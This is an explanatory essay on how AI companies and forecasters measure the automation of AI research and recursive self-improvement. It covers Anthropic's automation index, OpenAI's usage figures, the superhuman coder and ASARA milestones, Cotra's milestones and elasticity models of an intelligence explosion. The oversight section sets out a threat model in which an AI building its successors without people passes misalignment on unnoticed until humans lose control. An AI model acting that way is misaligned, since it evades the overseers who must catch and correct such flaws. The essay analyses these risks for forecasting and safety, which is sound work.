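Coding is only part of research, so a good measure of automation should cover the other parts too. Economists who study automation often use O\*NET, a database that breaks about 1,000 American jobs into tasks. Its entry for computer research scientists is too vague, so Epoch AI's *Toward an O\*NET for AI R&D* (2026) proposed a list of more than sixty tasks that make up AI R&D, from deciding which projects to continue to watching over training runs. It rated each task from 0 to 5 by how far current AI automates it. At level 3, AI does large chunks of the task under close direction, while a person makes the decisions and puts the pieces together. At level 4, AI does most of the task from a general request, while a person supervises, corrects and approves. At level 5, there is little or no human involvement.

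The R&D Automation Index, published in September in Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, applies this scale to the company's own work. According to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*, Anthropic used Slack messages and other internal records to judge how much of the work Claude was doing. It put 26% of its AI R&D at level 4, or "leads", in August, up from less than 1% in February. More than 90% was at level 3 or above, including that 26%, so Claude was a close collaborator, or level 3, on roughly two thirds of the work. No measured area reached level 5.

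Epoch AI describes its ratings as "quite subjective", and the line between levels 3 and 4 is particularly unclear. If Claude needed three corrections on a certain kind of task in February and one in August, an assessor might well move the task from "collaborates" to "leads", although the work takes nearly as long as before. A modest improvement in Claude could push the index up sharply if many tasks were just below the line in February. The weights matter too, since a share of tasks can differ greatly from a share of working hours. Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* reported that Anthropic acknowledges that the industry has no standard method and that using AI to assess AI's work is risky.

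Even so, loose definitions alone can't easily explain a rise from under 1% to 26% in six months, if Anthropic applied the same definitions throughout. The index is better evidence than the code figures that Claude's role is spreading beyond programming. It is also relevant to the successor claim because it measures how much supervision the work still needs.

### What OpenAI's researchers use

OpenAI's figures from September mostly measure how much AI its researchers use. By mid-August, the median researcher was using more than $600 of inference a day, and the top tenth more than $7,000. Over 250 working days, $600 a day comes to $150,000, as much as many programmers earn in a year. OpenAI also counted 3.1 eight-hour days of agent work for every eight-hour day of human labour. Before June, its agents had run for fewer hours in total than its people worked.

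A company that lets its staff use this much of a scarce resource presumably thinks the use is worthwhile. But the dollar figures are based on the prices outside customers pay. OpenAI's own cost may be much lower, and its researchers don't pay it themselves. The Next Web made a similar point about a separate OpenAI paper on staff use of its coding agent, Codex, noting that near-universal use of a product inside the company that sells it is not the same as ordinary demand. The count of agent-workdays measures time rather than results, so eight hours an agent spends on a dead end add as much to it as eight hours spent finding a bug.

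OpenAI also reports that the number of experiments per active experimenter reached a record in August. This measure is closer to actual research, and it rose along with Codex use. But OpenAI points out that its computing power has grown a great deal since 2025. Researchers with more chips would have run more experiments even without Codex.

The agents still need a lot of human help. People intervened at least once in over half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours. High-level planning made up a tiny fraction of the text that agents produced, but this probably understates how much they contributed to planning, because a decision about what to do next may take one sentence while the code to carry it out takes thousands of lines.

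OpenAI's most persuasive evidence is a drop in researchers' requests for technical help. Researchers now post fewer of them in one of the main internal channels, and as far as OpenAI knows the questions haven't moved to another channel run by people. Several teams that held office hours for researchers with broken experiments saw attendance fall, and one team stopped holding them. This is more persuasive than a rise in spending or running time, which can happen without any benefit, because researchers who stop queuing for help have probably got rid of a real delay.

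OpenAI concludes that its findings are "consistent with" its staff's widespread impression that agents are meaningfully speeding up research. It also says it has met its goal of building an automated "research intern", a system that can do well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. The data fit these careful claims, but they would also fit a speedup anywhere from slight to large.

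### Why the share of work says little about speed

Suppose the people at a laboratory complete 74 equally valuable tasks a month. They then get AI agents, which lead another 26 tasks a month while the people carry on as before, so AI leads 26% of the laboratory's tasks. If the new tasks are as valuable as the old ones, the laboratory completes the equivalent of 100 original tasks instead of 74, a speedup of 1.35. If each new task is worth a tenth as much, the speedup is less than 1.04, and if the new tasks are worthless, there is no speedup. By the same reasoning, if AI led 90% of the tasks, the speedup could be anywhere from none to tenfold.

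Much of what AI does inside these companies is extra work of this kind. In April, Claude made more than 800 fixes that cut one class of errors at Anthropic by a factor of a thousand. The engineer in charge estimated that a person would have needed four years. Anthropic presents this as work that wouldn't have happened otherwise, so it would be wrong to say Claude saved four years. Anthropic gained a more reliable service, which may help customers a lot but contribute little to the next model. An earlier study of Anthropic's engineers also found that they were taking on tasks they had previously neglected.

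Even work that matters can pile up waiting for human review. Suppose a company's engineers used to write and merge ten changes a day. Agents now write eighty, but the engineers only have time to check fifteen. AI writes all the code, but the company merges only one and a half times as much as before. At Anthropic, human review became a bottleneck as the amount of code grew, an instance of what computer scientists call Amdahl's law. An automated Claude reviewer now reads proposed changes as well. When Anthropic tested it on past claude.ai incidents, the reviewer would have caught about a third of the bugs behind them. This is useful, but people still have to check changes because about two thirds of such bugs would get through.

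The share of work done by AI can also understate the speedup. The crash that Claude fixed in two hours would count as a single task in an index, even though tens of thousands of training jobs depended on the fix. A laboratory where AI did only 5% of the work could gain a lot if that 5% had been holding up everyone else. By contrast, the programmers in METR's early-2025 trial handed some of their work to AI and took longer to finish.

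Reports on the automation index have tended to skip this step. Ghaffary, in *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development*, called the 26% the clearest indication yet that AI can help speed up the development of future models. Researchers sometimes define automation in a way that assumes it speeds up research. *When AI Builds AI*, a report on a July 2025 workshop held by CSET, a Georgetown University research centre, defines "AI R&D automation" as any use of AI that accelerates progress in AI R&D. Under that definition, nobody could find a case where automation didn't speed up research.

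To tell whether its research has sped up, a company has to measure what that research produces. In OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence*, the company's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposes that developers publish their models' perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text it hasn't seen. Lower perplexity means better prediction. On OpenAI's main test data, the logarithm of perplexity was about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 and 0.91 for GPT-4, and it is now below 0.8. A dated series of these figures would show whether progress in this kind of training had sped up. It wouldn't show how much of the change came from AI's help, because more computing power also lowers perplexity.

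In April 2026, when Claude was already writing most of Anthropic's code, Anthropic estimated that AI's effect was "well short of" a sustained doubling of the company's overall pace of progress, according to METR. It added that the gains were mainly in carrying out engineering work and much less in research judgement. Anthropic hasn't published its method, and outsiders still can't check most of the relevant data. In METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative.

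## The view that only AI building its successor unaided counts

Some people would not call any of this recursive self-improvement as long as humans still did part of the work, however fast that work became. They reserve the term for the successor claim. In the version of the test that Clark gave Axios, someone tells an AI, "Make a better version of yourself", and it does so on its own.

The word "better" matters because AI agents can already produce worse models unaided. *Import AI 455* (2026), an earlier issue of Clark's newsletter, describes PostTrainBench, a benchmark in which agents train small open models further to raise their scores. In April the best agents scored 25% to 28%, compared with 51% for the versions the models' developers had tuned. Hardly anyone would call this AI building its successor, since the agents did worse than people and the models were much weaker than the agents.

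### Why draw the line at zero people

One reason for this view is oversight. While people write the code or choose the experiments, they see some of what goes into a new model and can refuse to continue. If an AI does all of the work, it could pass a flaw to its successor without anyone noticing. Anthropic warns that today's rare cases of misalignment, in which a model acts against its developers' intentions, could compound from one generation to the next until people lose control.

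Clark illustrates the worry with a method for keeping AI safe that is 99.9% accurate each time a model builds the next one. After 50 generations the accuracy is 0.999 to the power of 50, or about 95%, and after 500 it is about 61%. This assumes that each generation adds its own errors and never corrects earlier ones. At four generations a year, 500 would take 125 years, so the example is only alarming if generations become very short or the method is less reliable. A method that was 99% accurate would fall to about 61% in 50 generations. Anthropic also allows for a better outcome, in which the models are good enough at research to solve safety problems that people have not, or wise enough to stop.

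The other reason is that people limit the pace. If a team needs two weeks to agree on what the next model should be, each generation takes at least two weeks, however quick the AI is. Anthropic expects that once people are no longer needed, the pace will depend entirely on the amount of compute and how fast AI finds ways to use it more efficiently.

These are good reasons to care whether AI can build its successor unaided, but much of the trouble could start before it can. In the future Anthropic thinks most likely, people still set research directions, and a company of 100 people could do the work of 10,000 or even 100,000. Each employee would then be responsible for the work of at least a hundred people and could not check much of it. Anthropic says it is worried about that future too.

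Under a strict reading, a company could also evade the threshold by keeping one employee to approve each training run, since it could then truthfully deny that its AI builds successors unaided. But Anthropic expects people in a fully automated laboratory to move into oversight and verification, so it can't mean that any human involvement disqualifies the AI. It doesn't specify which kinds of involvement count as help rather than supervision.

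### Milestones for coding and research

Forecasters need an event they can date, so they have tried to specify what an AI would have to be able to do. Kokotajlo and Lifland wrote their forecast to accompany AI 2027, a 2025 scenario about the next few years of AI. Their first milestone is the superhuman coder, an AI that does the coding in AI research 30 times as fast as the company's best coder. In addition, 5% of the company's compute must be enough to run 30 of these agents for every human researcher. Coding includes setting up experiments but not thinking of them or deciding which to run. They expect elite human scientists to still direct the research at this stage, so a superhuman coder wouldn't satisfy the view that only unaided AI counts.

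A company could check for a superhuman coder without laying anyone off. It would time its best coder and the AI on the same tasks, then work out how many agents 5% of its compute could run. The result would depend on which tasks it chose and how it averaged the speeds. If an AI finished 98 tasks out of 100 at 60 times human speed and never managed the other two, it's unclear whether the AI would count as 30 times as fast "on average". The required number of agents is also uncertain, because *Forecasting time to automated superhuman coders*, a companion piece, specifies 30 agents for each research engineer instead of each researcher. A company with 1,000 researchers, 400 of them engineers, would need 12,000 agents by that definition instead of 30,000.

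The superhuman AI researcher has to meet the same standard across the best researcher's whole job, including choosing experiments. This milestone leaves no research for people to do, but it is much harder to test. A coding task usually ends within hours or days with a program that works or doesn't, but it can take months to learn whether a researcher chose the right problem.

The AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025), the successor to the AI 2027 forecast, relaxed both milestones. Its automated coder, using 5% of the compute, only has to keep the project moving as fast without human coders as it would with human coders and no AI. Its superhuman AI researcher, using another 1% of the compute, must also match the research taste of a staff made up entirely of people as good as the company's best. The new model drops the requirements for 30 times the speed and 30 times the numbers. Cunningham's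 collection of definitions still lists the old wording under the new model, confusing two different milestones that share a name.

Forethought, a research organisation, uses the term ASARA, short for "AI Systems for AI R&D Automation". In an earlier paper that Cunningham quotes, Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson describe it as AI that could substitute for any remote R&D worker at a leading AI company. *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (Davidson and Houlden, 2025) describes it more concretely as AI that can replace every researcher at a company with 30 equally capable AI systems, each thinking at 30 times human speed. A company with 1,000 researchers would get 30,000 AIs, which together could do 900 times as much thinking in an hour as the researchers they replaced.

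This differs from the superhuman AI researcher in two ways. Since each AI only has to match the person it replaces, the new workforce is as good as the company's average researcher, not its best, although Davidson and Houlden elsewhere describe the starting point as AI that matches top experts. Davidson and Houlden also specify how fast the AI thinks, whereas Kokotajlo and Lifland specify how fast it finishes tasks. An AI that thinks 30 times as fast as a person but needs three times as many steps will finish only 10 times as fast. Anyone can measure how quickly an AI writes out its reasoning, but there is no agreed way to compare that with the speed of human thought. The most convincing evidence for ASARA would come from a company that replaced its researchers with AIs and found that the AIs' work was as good.

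### Removing the people, then removing the AI

Ajeya Cotra, a forecaster at METR, proposed a simpler set of milestones in an April 2026 post on Planned Obsolescence. She asks how much output a field would lose if all its people vanished, and how much it would lose if its machines vanished, instead of listing skills.

Her example is farming. Without tractors and other machinery, harvests would probably fall by well over 90%. Without people they would fall by 100%, because no one would operate the machines. The two losses don't have to add up to 100%, since people and machines each make the other more productive. For the same reason, it makes little sense to ask what percentage of the harvest is "due to" tractors.

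Cotra's first milestone, adequacy, is reached when the machines can make some progress alone, however slowly. The second, parity, is reached when losing the machines would hurt progress more than losing the people would. The third, supremacy, is reached when output would rise if the people left. Chess has already reached this stage, because a human partner can only make a strong program play worse.

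The table applies her test to an invented laboratory at five dates. The figures are points gained per year on a capability index.

| Date | People and AI together | People removed | AI removed | Milestone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 | 0 | 10 | None |
| 2 | 24 | 1 | 10 | Adequacy |
| 3 | 40 | 12 | 10 | Parity |
| 4 | 60 | 48 | 10 | Cotra's "full automation" |
| 5 | 80 | 88 | 10 | Supremacy |

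At date 1, the laboratory would lose half its progress without AI and all of it without people. At date 2, AI alone gains one point a year. At date 3, removing the people would cut progress by 70% and removing the AI would cut it by 75%, so AI now matters slightly more, but dismissing the staff would still be a mistake. The fourth row uses a definition Cotra had proposed earlier in the year, under which AI R&D is fully automated if the leading company could fire all its technical staff and slow down by less than 25%. In this row, the company would slow down by 20%. Cotra admits that the 25% threshold is arbitrary.

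Cotra's test is clearer than the others about what to compare, but a company would have trouble running it. Short trials would make parity seem closer than it is. In April, Cotra thought that if agents had to take over all AI research, they would get badly stuck and progress would stop within weeks. A one-week trial might miss this, because training runs that people had already set up would still be finishing. Removing AI for a week would also be misleading, because engineers who had stopped writing code by hand would do terribly at first but might recover within months.

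Whether a laboratory reaches parity also depends on the size of its staff. Suppose AI alone would gain 8 points a year and people alone would gain 10, so the laboratory is short of parity. It could reach parity with the same AI by laying off enough people that the rest would gain only 6 without AI. Kokotajlo and Lifland noticed that the progress multiplier would also rise sharply if a company laid off staff it no longer needed, so they base the comparison on the number of researchers that past growth would predict.

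Cotra's test sets no limit on how much compute the AI may use when it works alone, while AI Futures Project sets one. She is fairly clear that her test removes everyone from AI research but leaves the people who make the chips and run the power stations. She has a separate set of three milestones for that work.

Adequacy is the closest of her milestones to the literal claim that AI can build its successor unaided. It may also be the hardest to detect because, as she points out, nobody would hand research over to AI the moment it could just barely manage it. She thought AI research had not reached adequacy but said this was "not entirely obvious", because a huge number of agents writing terrible code might make some progress over several years.

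### Fast with people, slow without them

AI can make a laboratory much faster even if the laboratory still can't do without its people. Suppose AI raises the invented laboratory's progress from 10 points a year to 100, but gets permanently stuck whenever nobody is there to help it. The laboratory is then ten times as fast as it would be without AI, but it hasn't even reached adequacy.

AI Futures Project's estimates for coding suggest that something like this could happen. *Q1 2026 timelines update* (2026) describes the automated coder milestone as the point at which a company would rather lay off all its software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering, which is Cotra's parity applied to coding. A reader asked how anyone would know when this point had come, and whether AI might make development 10 or 100 times as fast before companies could do without their engineers. *Q2.5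 2026 timelines update* (August 2026) gives Kokotajlo's estimate that AI was then making coders about twice as productive and would make them about 20 times as productive when the milestone arrived. The group's full model puts the second figure at 32.

If AI alone could just match the engineers alone, and the two together produced 20 times as much as either did alone, then dismissing the engineers would cut the company's coding output by 95%. The drop would be smaller if the company then gave the AI more compute. By this estimate the engineers would be contributing more than ever, but a reader who hears that coding has been "automated" will probably assume that they have become superfluous.

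Full replacement doesn't determine how fast progress would be either. Davidson and Houlden estimate that ASARA, with its 900-fold increase in thinking, would at first make software progress 2 to 32 times as fast as in 2020–2024, with a median of 8. Kokotajlo and Lifland consider what would happen if digital copies of a company's staff replaced them and finished tasks 30 times as fast. Each copy would have only a thirtieth as much compute per hour of its own working time. Extrapolating from informal polls of researchers, they guess that this would cut the copies' pace to 22% of what it would otherwise be, which reduces the speedup from 30 to about 7. To reach their multiplier of 25 for a superhuman AI researcher, they add more copies and raise them all to the level of the best researcher, then lower the result because near-identical copies share blind spots.

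Unaided AI could also be slow. Clark thinks even a relatively uncreative AI could probably keep improving itself, though more slowly than one with new ideas. At date 2 in the table, AI working alone gains one point a year, a tenth of what people would gain without AI. Under the strict definition, that laboratory has an AI capable of recursive self-improvement, while the laboratory gaining 100 points a year with human help does not.

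### What AI could do and what a laboratory lets it do

Work is automatable if an AI could do it, and automated only when an AI does it. Most of these definitions concern whether work is automatable. Clark's forecast for 2028 was for an AI that "could plausibly" build its successor autonomously, but Axios reported it as a model fully training its successor. Clark's wording makes the two easy to confuse, since he calls the milestone "no-human-involved AI R&D" and writes of it as something that "happens".

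In the invented laboratory, AI could do the research alone from date 2, but people still add something until date 5, so there is no reason to remove everyone before then if the laboratory can afford both compute and staff. A company might keep them even longer for safety or legal reasons. Davidson and Houlden exclude this possibility by assuming that research never pauses for people to understand what is happening, make sure it is safe or assess the legal risk. AI Futures Project now says that its forecasts assume development goes as fast as is technically feasible, and admits that it had not been clear about this before. Even if a forecast of when the automated coder arrives is correct, years could therefore pass before any company dismisses its coders. Conversely, a company short of money could replace its researchers with AI that was cheaper but worse.

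The argument about oversight depends on what companies actually automate. If an AI could build its successor but people still choose the experiments and check the results, those people can still catch mistakes. Capability is still worth tracking, because a company that could automate its research could remove people from it very quickly, and outsiders might not find out.

A laboratory could test for this capability without handing its main research programme over to AI. Clark expects that AI will first train a successor from start to finish with models below the frontier, since frontier models cost far more and depend on the hard work of many people. The laboratory could give agents a fixed amount of compute and six months without human help, then compare their model with its predecessor and with one that a human team had built on the same budget. If the agents' model beat its predecessor,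 AI research would have passed adequacy at that scale. The agents might still fail at the frontier, where they would have to succeed with far fewer failed training runs.

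## The view that the test is self-sustaining acceleration

Even if each AI can build its successor unaided, each generation may take longer to build than the last. Some economists therefore ask whether progress would keep getting faster if nobody added people or chips. Cunningham and colleagues call such progress "self-sustaining acceleration". They use this term instead of "recursive self-improvement", which Anthropic reserves for an AI that builds its successor fully autonomously.

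The test holds outside inputs fixed because AI companies have been roughly tripling theirs every year, and that growth alone might speed up a company's research without any help from AI. No company will freeze its hiring and chip orders to run the test directly, so the economists try to calculate the result from how strongly each part of the research process affects the others.

### Elasticity and the difficulty of new ideas

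They measure the effect of each input by its elasticity, the percentage change in an output caused by a 1% change in that input while the other inputs stay the same. If a laboratory with 1% more researchers makes 0.5% more discoveries, the elasticity of discoveries with respect to researchers is 0.5. For larger changes, a constant elasticity acts as an exponent, so doubling the number of researchers would multiply discoveries by 2^0.5, or about 1.4.

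Cunningham and colleagues start from a model of innovation that the economist Charles Jones published in 1995:

$$\dot{A} = L^{\lambda} A^{1-\beta}$$

Here A is algorithmic efficiency, Ȧ is how much it improves in a year, and L is the number of researchers. The exponent λ is usually below 1, because people working at the same time duplicate some of each other's work. The exponent on A combines two opposite effects. Existing methods help researchers find new ones, but earlier researchers have made the easy discoveries.

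If L stays fixed, how the growth rate changes depends on the exponent on A, which is the elasticity of new improvements with respect to existing efficiency. Suppose a laboratory's efficiency is 100 and growing by 50% a year. The table shows its growth rate after efficiency doubles and then doubles again.

| Elasticity | Growth at 100 | Growth at 200 | Growth at 400 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 50% | 35% | 25% |
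| 1 | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 1.5 | 50% | 71% | 100% |

Efficiency keeps rising in every row. Below an elasticity of 1, the growth rate gradually falls toward zero. At exactly 1, growth is exponential and steady. Above 1, the growth rate keeps rising even without new hires, and this is self-sustaining acceleration. Studies of industries from farming to semiconductors put the elasticity well below 1, so those industries needed more and more research to keep growing at the same rate. Studies of software and AI algorithms also put it below 1 when they leave out help from AI.

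### The loop that AI adds

AI gives efficiency a second way to affect research. Better algorithms make a more capable model, and the model helps to find the next algorithms. The strength of this loop is the product of its two links, and the total elasticity is the old direct effect plus the new loop:

$$\mathcal{E} = \varepsilon_{\dot{A},A} + \varepsilon_{\dot{A},C}\,\varepsilon_{C,A}$$

C is the model's capability, and each ε is the elasticity of the first quantity in its subscript with respect to the second. Suppose the direct effect is 0.4. If 1% more efficiency gives 0.5% more capability, and 1% more capability gives 0.8% more new improvements, the loop adds 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.4. AI has then doubled the total to 0.8, but growth still slows down. If later models are more useful, so that 1% more capability gives 1.4% more improvements, the loop adds 0.7 and the total is 1.1.

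I. J. Good overlooked the first of these cases when he predicted an intelligence explosion. At a total of 0.8, every machine can design a better one, as he said, but each doubling of efficiency takes longer than the last.

Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), by Eth and Davidson, uses a simple model to show how progress can slow even as the AI workforce keeps doubling. One AI researcher, running on a fixed set of chips, writes one paper a month. After two months, its two papers have made AI twice as efficient, so the same chips can run two researchers. If the next doubling in efficiency takes 6 papers, the two researchers need 3 months. If the one after that takes 18, four researchers need 4.5 months.

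Now suppose the second doubling takes only 3 papers and the third 4.5. The doublings then take 2 months, 1.5 months and a little over 1 month, and the model reaches infinity after 8 months. Ideas still get harder to find, but the number of papers needed grows by only half each time while the workforce doubles, so each doubling takes less time than the last.

### Turning the condition into something measurable

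Nobody can directly observe how strongly capability affects discovery. To get closer to measurable quantities, Cunningham and colleagues combine human researchers, AI researchers and experiment compute into one quantity called research effort, R. They assume that all effort, human or AI, runs into the increasing difficulty of research in the same way, which lets them use the history of human research to predict what AI research will do. The condition then becomes

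$$\frac{\varepsilon_{\dot{A},R}}{1-\varepsilon_{\dot{A},A}} \times \varepsilon_{R,C} \times \varepsilon_{C,A} > 1$$

The fraction is the return to research, the percentage by which efficiency eventually rises for each 1% increase in effort. Its denominator gets larger as ideas get harder to find. When efficiency grows steadily, the return equals the growth rate of efficiency divided by the growth rate of effort. If effort has to triple every year for efficiency to triple every year, the return is 1.

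The middle term is the response of research effort to capability, or how much more research effectively gets done because the model is better. The last term is the response of capability to algorithmic efficiency. If the product of the three terms is greater than 1, each gain leads to a larger one.

### The calibration

Cunningham and colleagues calculate a return to research of 1. They use an estimate that algorithmic efficiency triples each year, and they assume that research effort has also tripled each year, since the staff of leading laboratories has grown two- to threefold a year and the world's stock of AI chips about 3.3-fold.

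They use the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) for the last term. Across past models, a 2.7-fold increase in training compute goes with a rise of about 6.5 points, which implies about 15 points for a tenfold increase. They assume that an efficiency gain raises capability as much as an equal gain in compute, and they define one unit of capability as one index point, so the last term is 6.5.

They had almost no evidence for the middle term, x, which is the extra research effort from one more index point, so they worked out how large it would have to be. The condition 1 × x × 6.5 > 1 requires x to be above about 15%. Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point more than Claude Opus 4.7, so the condition would hold if switching to the newer model raised Anthropic's research productivity by more than about 15%.

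The figure has an intuitive explanation. Tripling algorithmic efficiency adds about 7 points to the index. With a return of 1, the next tripling comes just as quickly only if research effort also triples, and a gain of about 15% per point compounds to nearly that over 7 points. Companies have largely got this extra effort by hiring people and buying chips. In a self-sustaining acceleration, the better model would have to supply all of it.

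To check whether x is that high, Cunningham and colleagues compared two dates. When Claude 3.7 Sonnet came out in February 2025, studies had not shown conclusively that AI made engineers more productive. Later, Anthropic staff surveyed for the release of Claude Mythos Preview reported a fourfold uplift. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9% per point, since the sixteenth root of 4 is about 1.09. Multiplying 0.09 by 6.5 gives about 0.6, so the condition fails.

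A product of 0.6 still implies quite strong feedback. If the elasticities stayed the same, a 1% gain in efficiency would eventually lead to another 0.6%, then 0.36%, and so on, for a total of 2.5%. A company that kept adding staff and chips could eventually progress much faster than it would without the loop. But if it stopped adding them, its progress would slow.

### How easily the verdict changes

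The table changes one assumption at a time and leaves the rest of the calculation alone.

| Changed assumption | Product |
|---|---|
| None | 0.6 |
| The true uplift is 2 | 0.3 |
| The fourfold uplift applies only to staff time, which is a third of research effort | 0.2 |
| Algorithmic efficiency grows tenfold a year | 1.2 |
| Uplift was 2 after the first 12 points, then doubled over the last 4 | 1.1 |

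The second and third rows are good reasons to think 0.6 is too high. Cunningham and colleagues say the staff's fourfold estimate is very likely an overestimate. They also point out that research effort rises by less than people's productivity does, because people are only one input. One estimate they cite puts researchers' pay at about a third of the cost of developing a model. The calculation also combines figures for two different models, since the uplift is for people using Mythos Preview and the 16 points are for Opus 4.8.

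The tenfold row uses Epoch AI's best guess for the whole training process, whereas the threefold estimate covers only the early stage in which a model learns from huge amounts of text. Using the tenfold figure is enough to reverse the conclusion. But growth in research effort and growth in efficiency have to be measured over the same period, and effort has probably also grown faster recently. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute spent on running coding models had grown 100-fold in six months. If total effort had also grown tenfold a year, the product would be back at 0.6.

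The numbers in the last row are invented, but Cunningham and colleagues expect a change in that direction. The 9% is an average over 16 points. They think the return per point has been rising, because the move from GPT-4 to GPT-5 helped researchers far more than the move from GPT-1 to GPT-2. In a note for METR, two of the economists call the calibration "very loose" and say they can't rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

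### Forethought's r

Researchers at Forethought use a simpler measure called r, the number of times software doubles when the total research input so far doubles. Software here means everything that improves AI except the chips. If growth is steady, r is the same as the return to research. The other two terms disappear because Forethought considers the case where AI has replaced every researcher and the stock of chips is fixed. Doubling the quality of the software would then double the research workforce, so the test is whether r is above 1. If it is, there would be a software intelligence explosion.

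An r of 1.5 is therefore compatible with a product of 0.6, because the r applies to a future laboratory with no human researchers and the product applies to Anthropic in 2026, where better models raise research effort much less. With the economists' own return of 1, a fully automated laboratory would be exactly on the borderline of self-sustaining acceleration.

Eth and Davidson collected estimates of r from several fields. The central estimate was 1.4 for image recognition (with a range from 0.8 to 2.4), 0.8 for computer chess, 1.1 for linear programming (a standard way of finding the best plan under constraints) and 3.5 for programs that solve logic puzzles. These figures mostly measure efficiency and leave out new abilities, so Eth and Davidson raised their best guess to between 1 and 4. They then lowered it to between 0.5 and 2, because past gains came while researchers were also getting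 more compute for experiments.

Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill (2025), in *Once AI Research is Automated, Will AI Progress Accelerate?*, use an estimate of 1.2 for r, with a range from 0.4 to 3.6, and give the software loop about a 50% chance of sustaining acceleration by itself. A newer analysis found central estimates between 1.2 and 1.9 in three areas of AI research. Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, calculate that progress would be ten times as fast as today within about a year and a half of full automation if r stayed at such levels and nothing else slowed progress.

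These estimates slightly favour an explosion. They often measure research effort by the number of researchers, and they come from a period when compute was growing. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to measure whether extra labour can make up for scarce experiment compute, but the results were inconclusive.

An r below 1 would not guarantee a calm transition either. With an r of 0.7 and a first doubling that takes a month, the next four doublings would take 41, 55, 74 and 100 days, so software would still become about 30 times as good in ten months.

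### Accelerating at what?

The condition only requires models to get better at improving algorithms. Cunningham and colleagues call this a narrow capability and distinguish it from the broad capabilities that most of the economy would pay for. For broad capabilities to accelerate too, efficiency gains would have to keep carrying over to them. The gains might not carry over, because many broad skills depend on data that a better algorithm can't supply.

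The economists think near-term acceleration is more likely to be narrow, occurring mainly in tasks where a computer can check the answer, such as programming and mathematics. It might not stay narrow, because a system working only to raise benchmark scores could discover how to learn from very few examples, which would help with almost everything.

An acceleration could also be short-lived. Suppose training a model involves two processes that cost $50 million each, and AI can improve only one of them. Halving the cost of that process brings the total from $100 million to $75 million, and halving it again brings the total to $62.5 million. However good the AI gets, the total never falls below $50 million, so overall efficiency can at most double. Some improvements also have a natural limit. For example, code that already gets half of a chip's theoretical performance can become at most twice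 as fast.

Some evidence suggests that AI agents quickly run out of easy improvements. In a METR experiment, agents tried to speed up the training of a small language model. They found cheap improvements at first, but their results levelled off after a few thousand dollars of spending per run, while spending on human labour kept producing gains for longer. This was only one task, and better agents may get further.

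### When the money is part of the loop

So far compute has counted as an outside input. But better models also bring in more revenue, which buys chips and data for making still better models. If the loop includes revenue, its effect adds to that of better algorithms. A laboratory with an algorithmic loop of 0.6 could pass the test if the loops through revenue added another 0.5.

Two people can therefore agree on every fact about a company but disagree about whether its acceleration is self-sustaining, because one holds compute fixed and the other lets the company buy more. The question is even harder to settle because, as Cunningham and colleagues note, AI companies pay for most of their spending with outside investment rather than revenue. That money is arguably part of the loop if investors provide it because the models have improved, but it is an outside input if they are simply enthusiastic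 about AI.

Davidson and colleagues widen the loop differently, to include AI that designs better chips and robots that build them. The r values of the loops add together, so each additional loop makes acceleration more likely. They put the chance of acceleration at about 75% for software and chip design together, and about 90% with chip production as well. These are rough guesses that assume full automation and no deliberate slowing by people. The wider loops are also slower, because new factories take years to build.

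### What a local measurement can't tell

An elasticity measured today may not hold next year. This is Toby Ord's main criticism of the test in Forethought's *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026). He considers an intelligence explosion in the strict mathematical sense, in which capability approaches infinity at a finite date. Whether that happens depends on the whole future path of the feedback, so a measurement over a limited range can neither confirm it nor rule it out. He still counts an elasticity above 1 as limited evidence for an explosion.

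Ord also argues that the usual equations leave out the generation time, the time one trip round the loop takes. In the example that reached infinity after 8 months, the doublings had to become ever shorter, without limit. If a generation can never take less than, say, a week, only a finite number of generations fit before any given date, and each adds a finite amount. Progress could keep accelerating, but it would never reach infinity. Generations now take far longer than a week, since a single large training run can take three months or more, according to Chan and colleagues.

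Whether progress appears to accelerate also depends on the scale used to measure it. Chess programs have improved roughly linearly on the Elo scale, the standard rating system for players, but their odds of beating a fixed opponent have grown exponentially. This is less of a problem for algorithmic efficiency because it has a natural unit, the amount of compute saved.

For anyone worried about safety, Ord's most important objection is that acceleration may be the wrong thing to look for. If AI made research ten times as fast and the speedup then stayed constant, the world would get a decade of progress every year. This would fail the economists' test because the speedup would not be growing, but governments would have hardly any more time to react than if it were.

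### Two rival tests

*Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* borrows an idea from the study of epidemics. An infection spreads if each case causes more than one new case, and the paper defines a similar reproduction number for improvements in AI:

$$\mathcal{R}_{AI} = \frac{\chi a}{\sigma}$$

Here, a is how much a more capable AI could raise research productivity, χ is the fraction of that gain that survives testing and review and reaches the next system, and σ is how fast research gets harder. Improvements amplify themselves when the formula's value is above 1. The formula is algebraically the same as the economists' three-term product if capability means the logarithm of algorithmic efficiency and the delay between generations is ignored.

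The model adds χ and the delay. Even a brilliant AI has a low χ if its ideas sit in a queue for human review, and a long delay can make a self-amplifying process look like ordinary progress at first. Fast progress is therefore neither necessary nor sufficient for passing the test. In the model, a group of laboratories can also pass together when each would fail alone, because they learn from one another.

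In the paper's simulations, a temporary spell above 1 has lasting effects. Without any feedback, the simulated AI takes 24 years to reach a level labelled artificial general intelligence and 96 years to reach superintelligence. With a weak spell that ends before the AI reaches the first level, the times fall to about 13 and 25 years. These settings are illustrative, and nobody has yet measured the real values of a, χ and σ.

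Sunehag (2026), in *From Grind to Grasp*, proposes a test based on work instead of time. A system shows "positive recursive gain" if it contributes to a successor that either needs less work than the system did to make a further gain of similar size, or makes a bigger gain with the same resources. Recursive self-improvement requires such gains to continue from one generation to the next.

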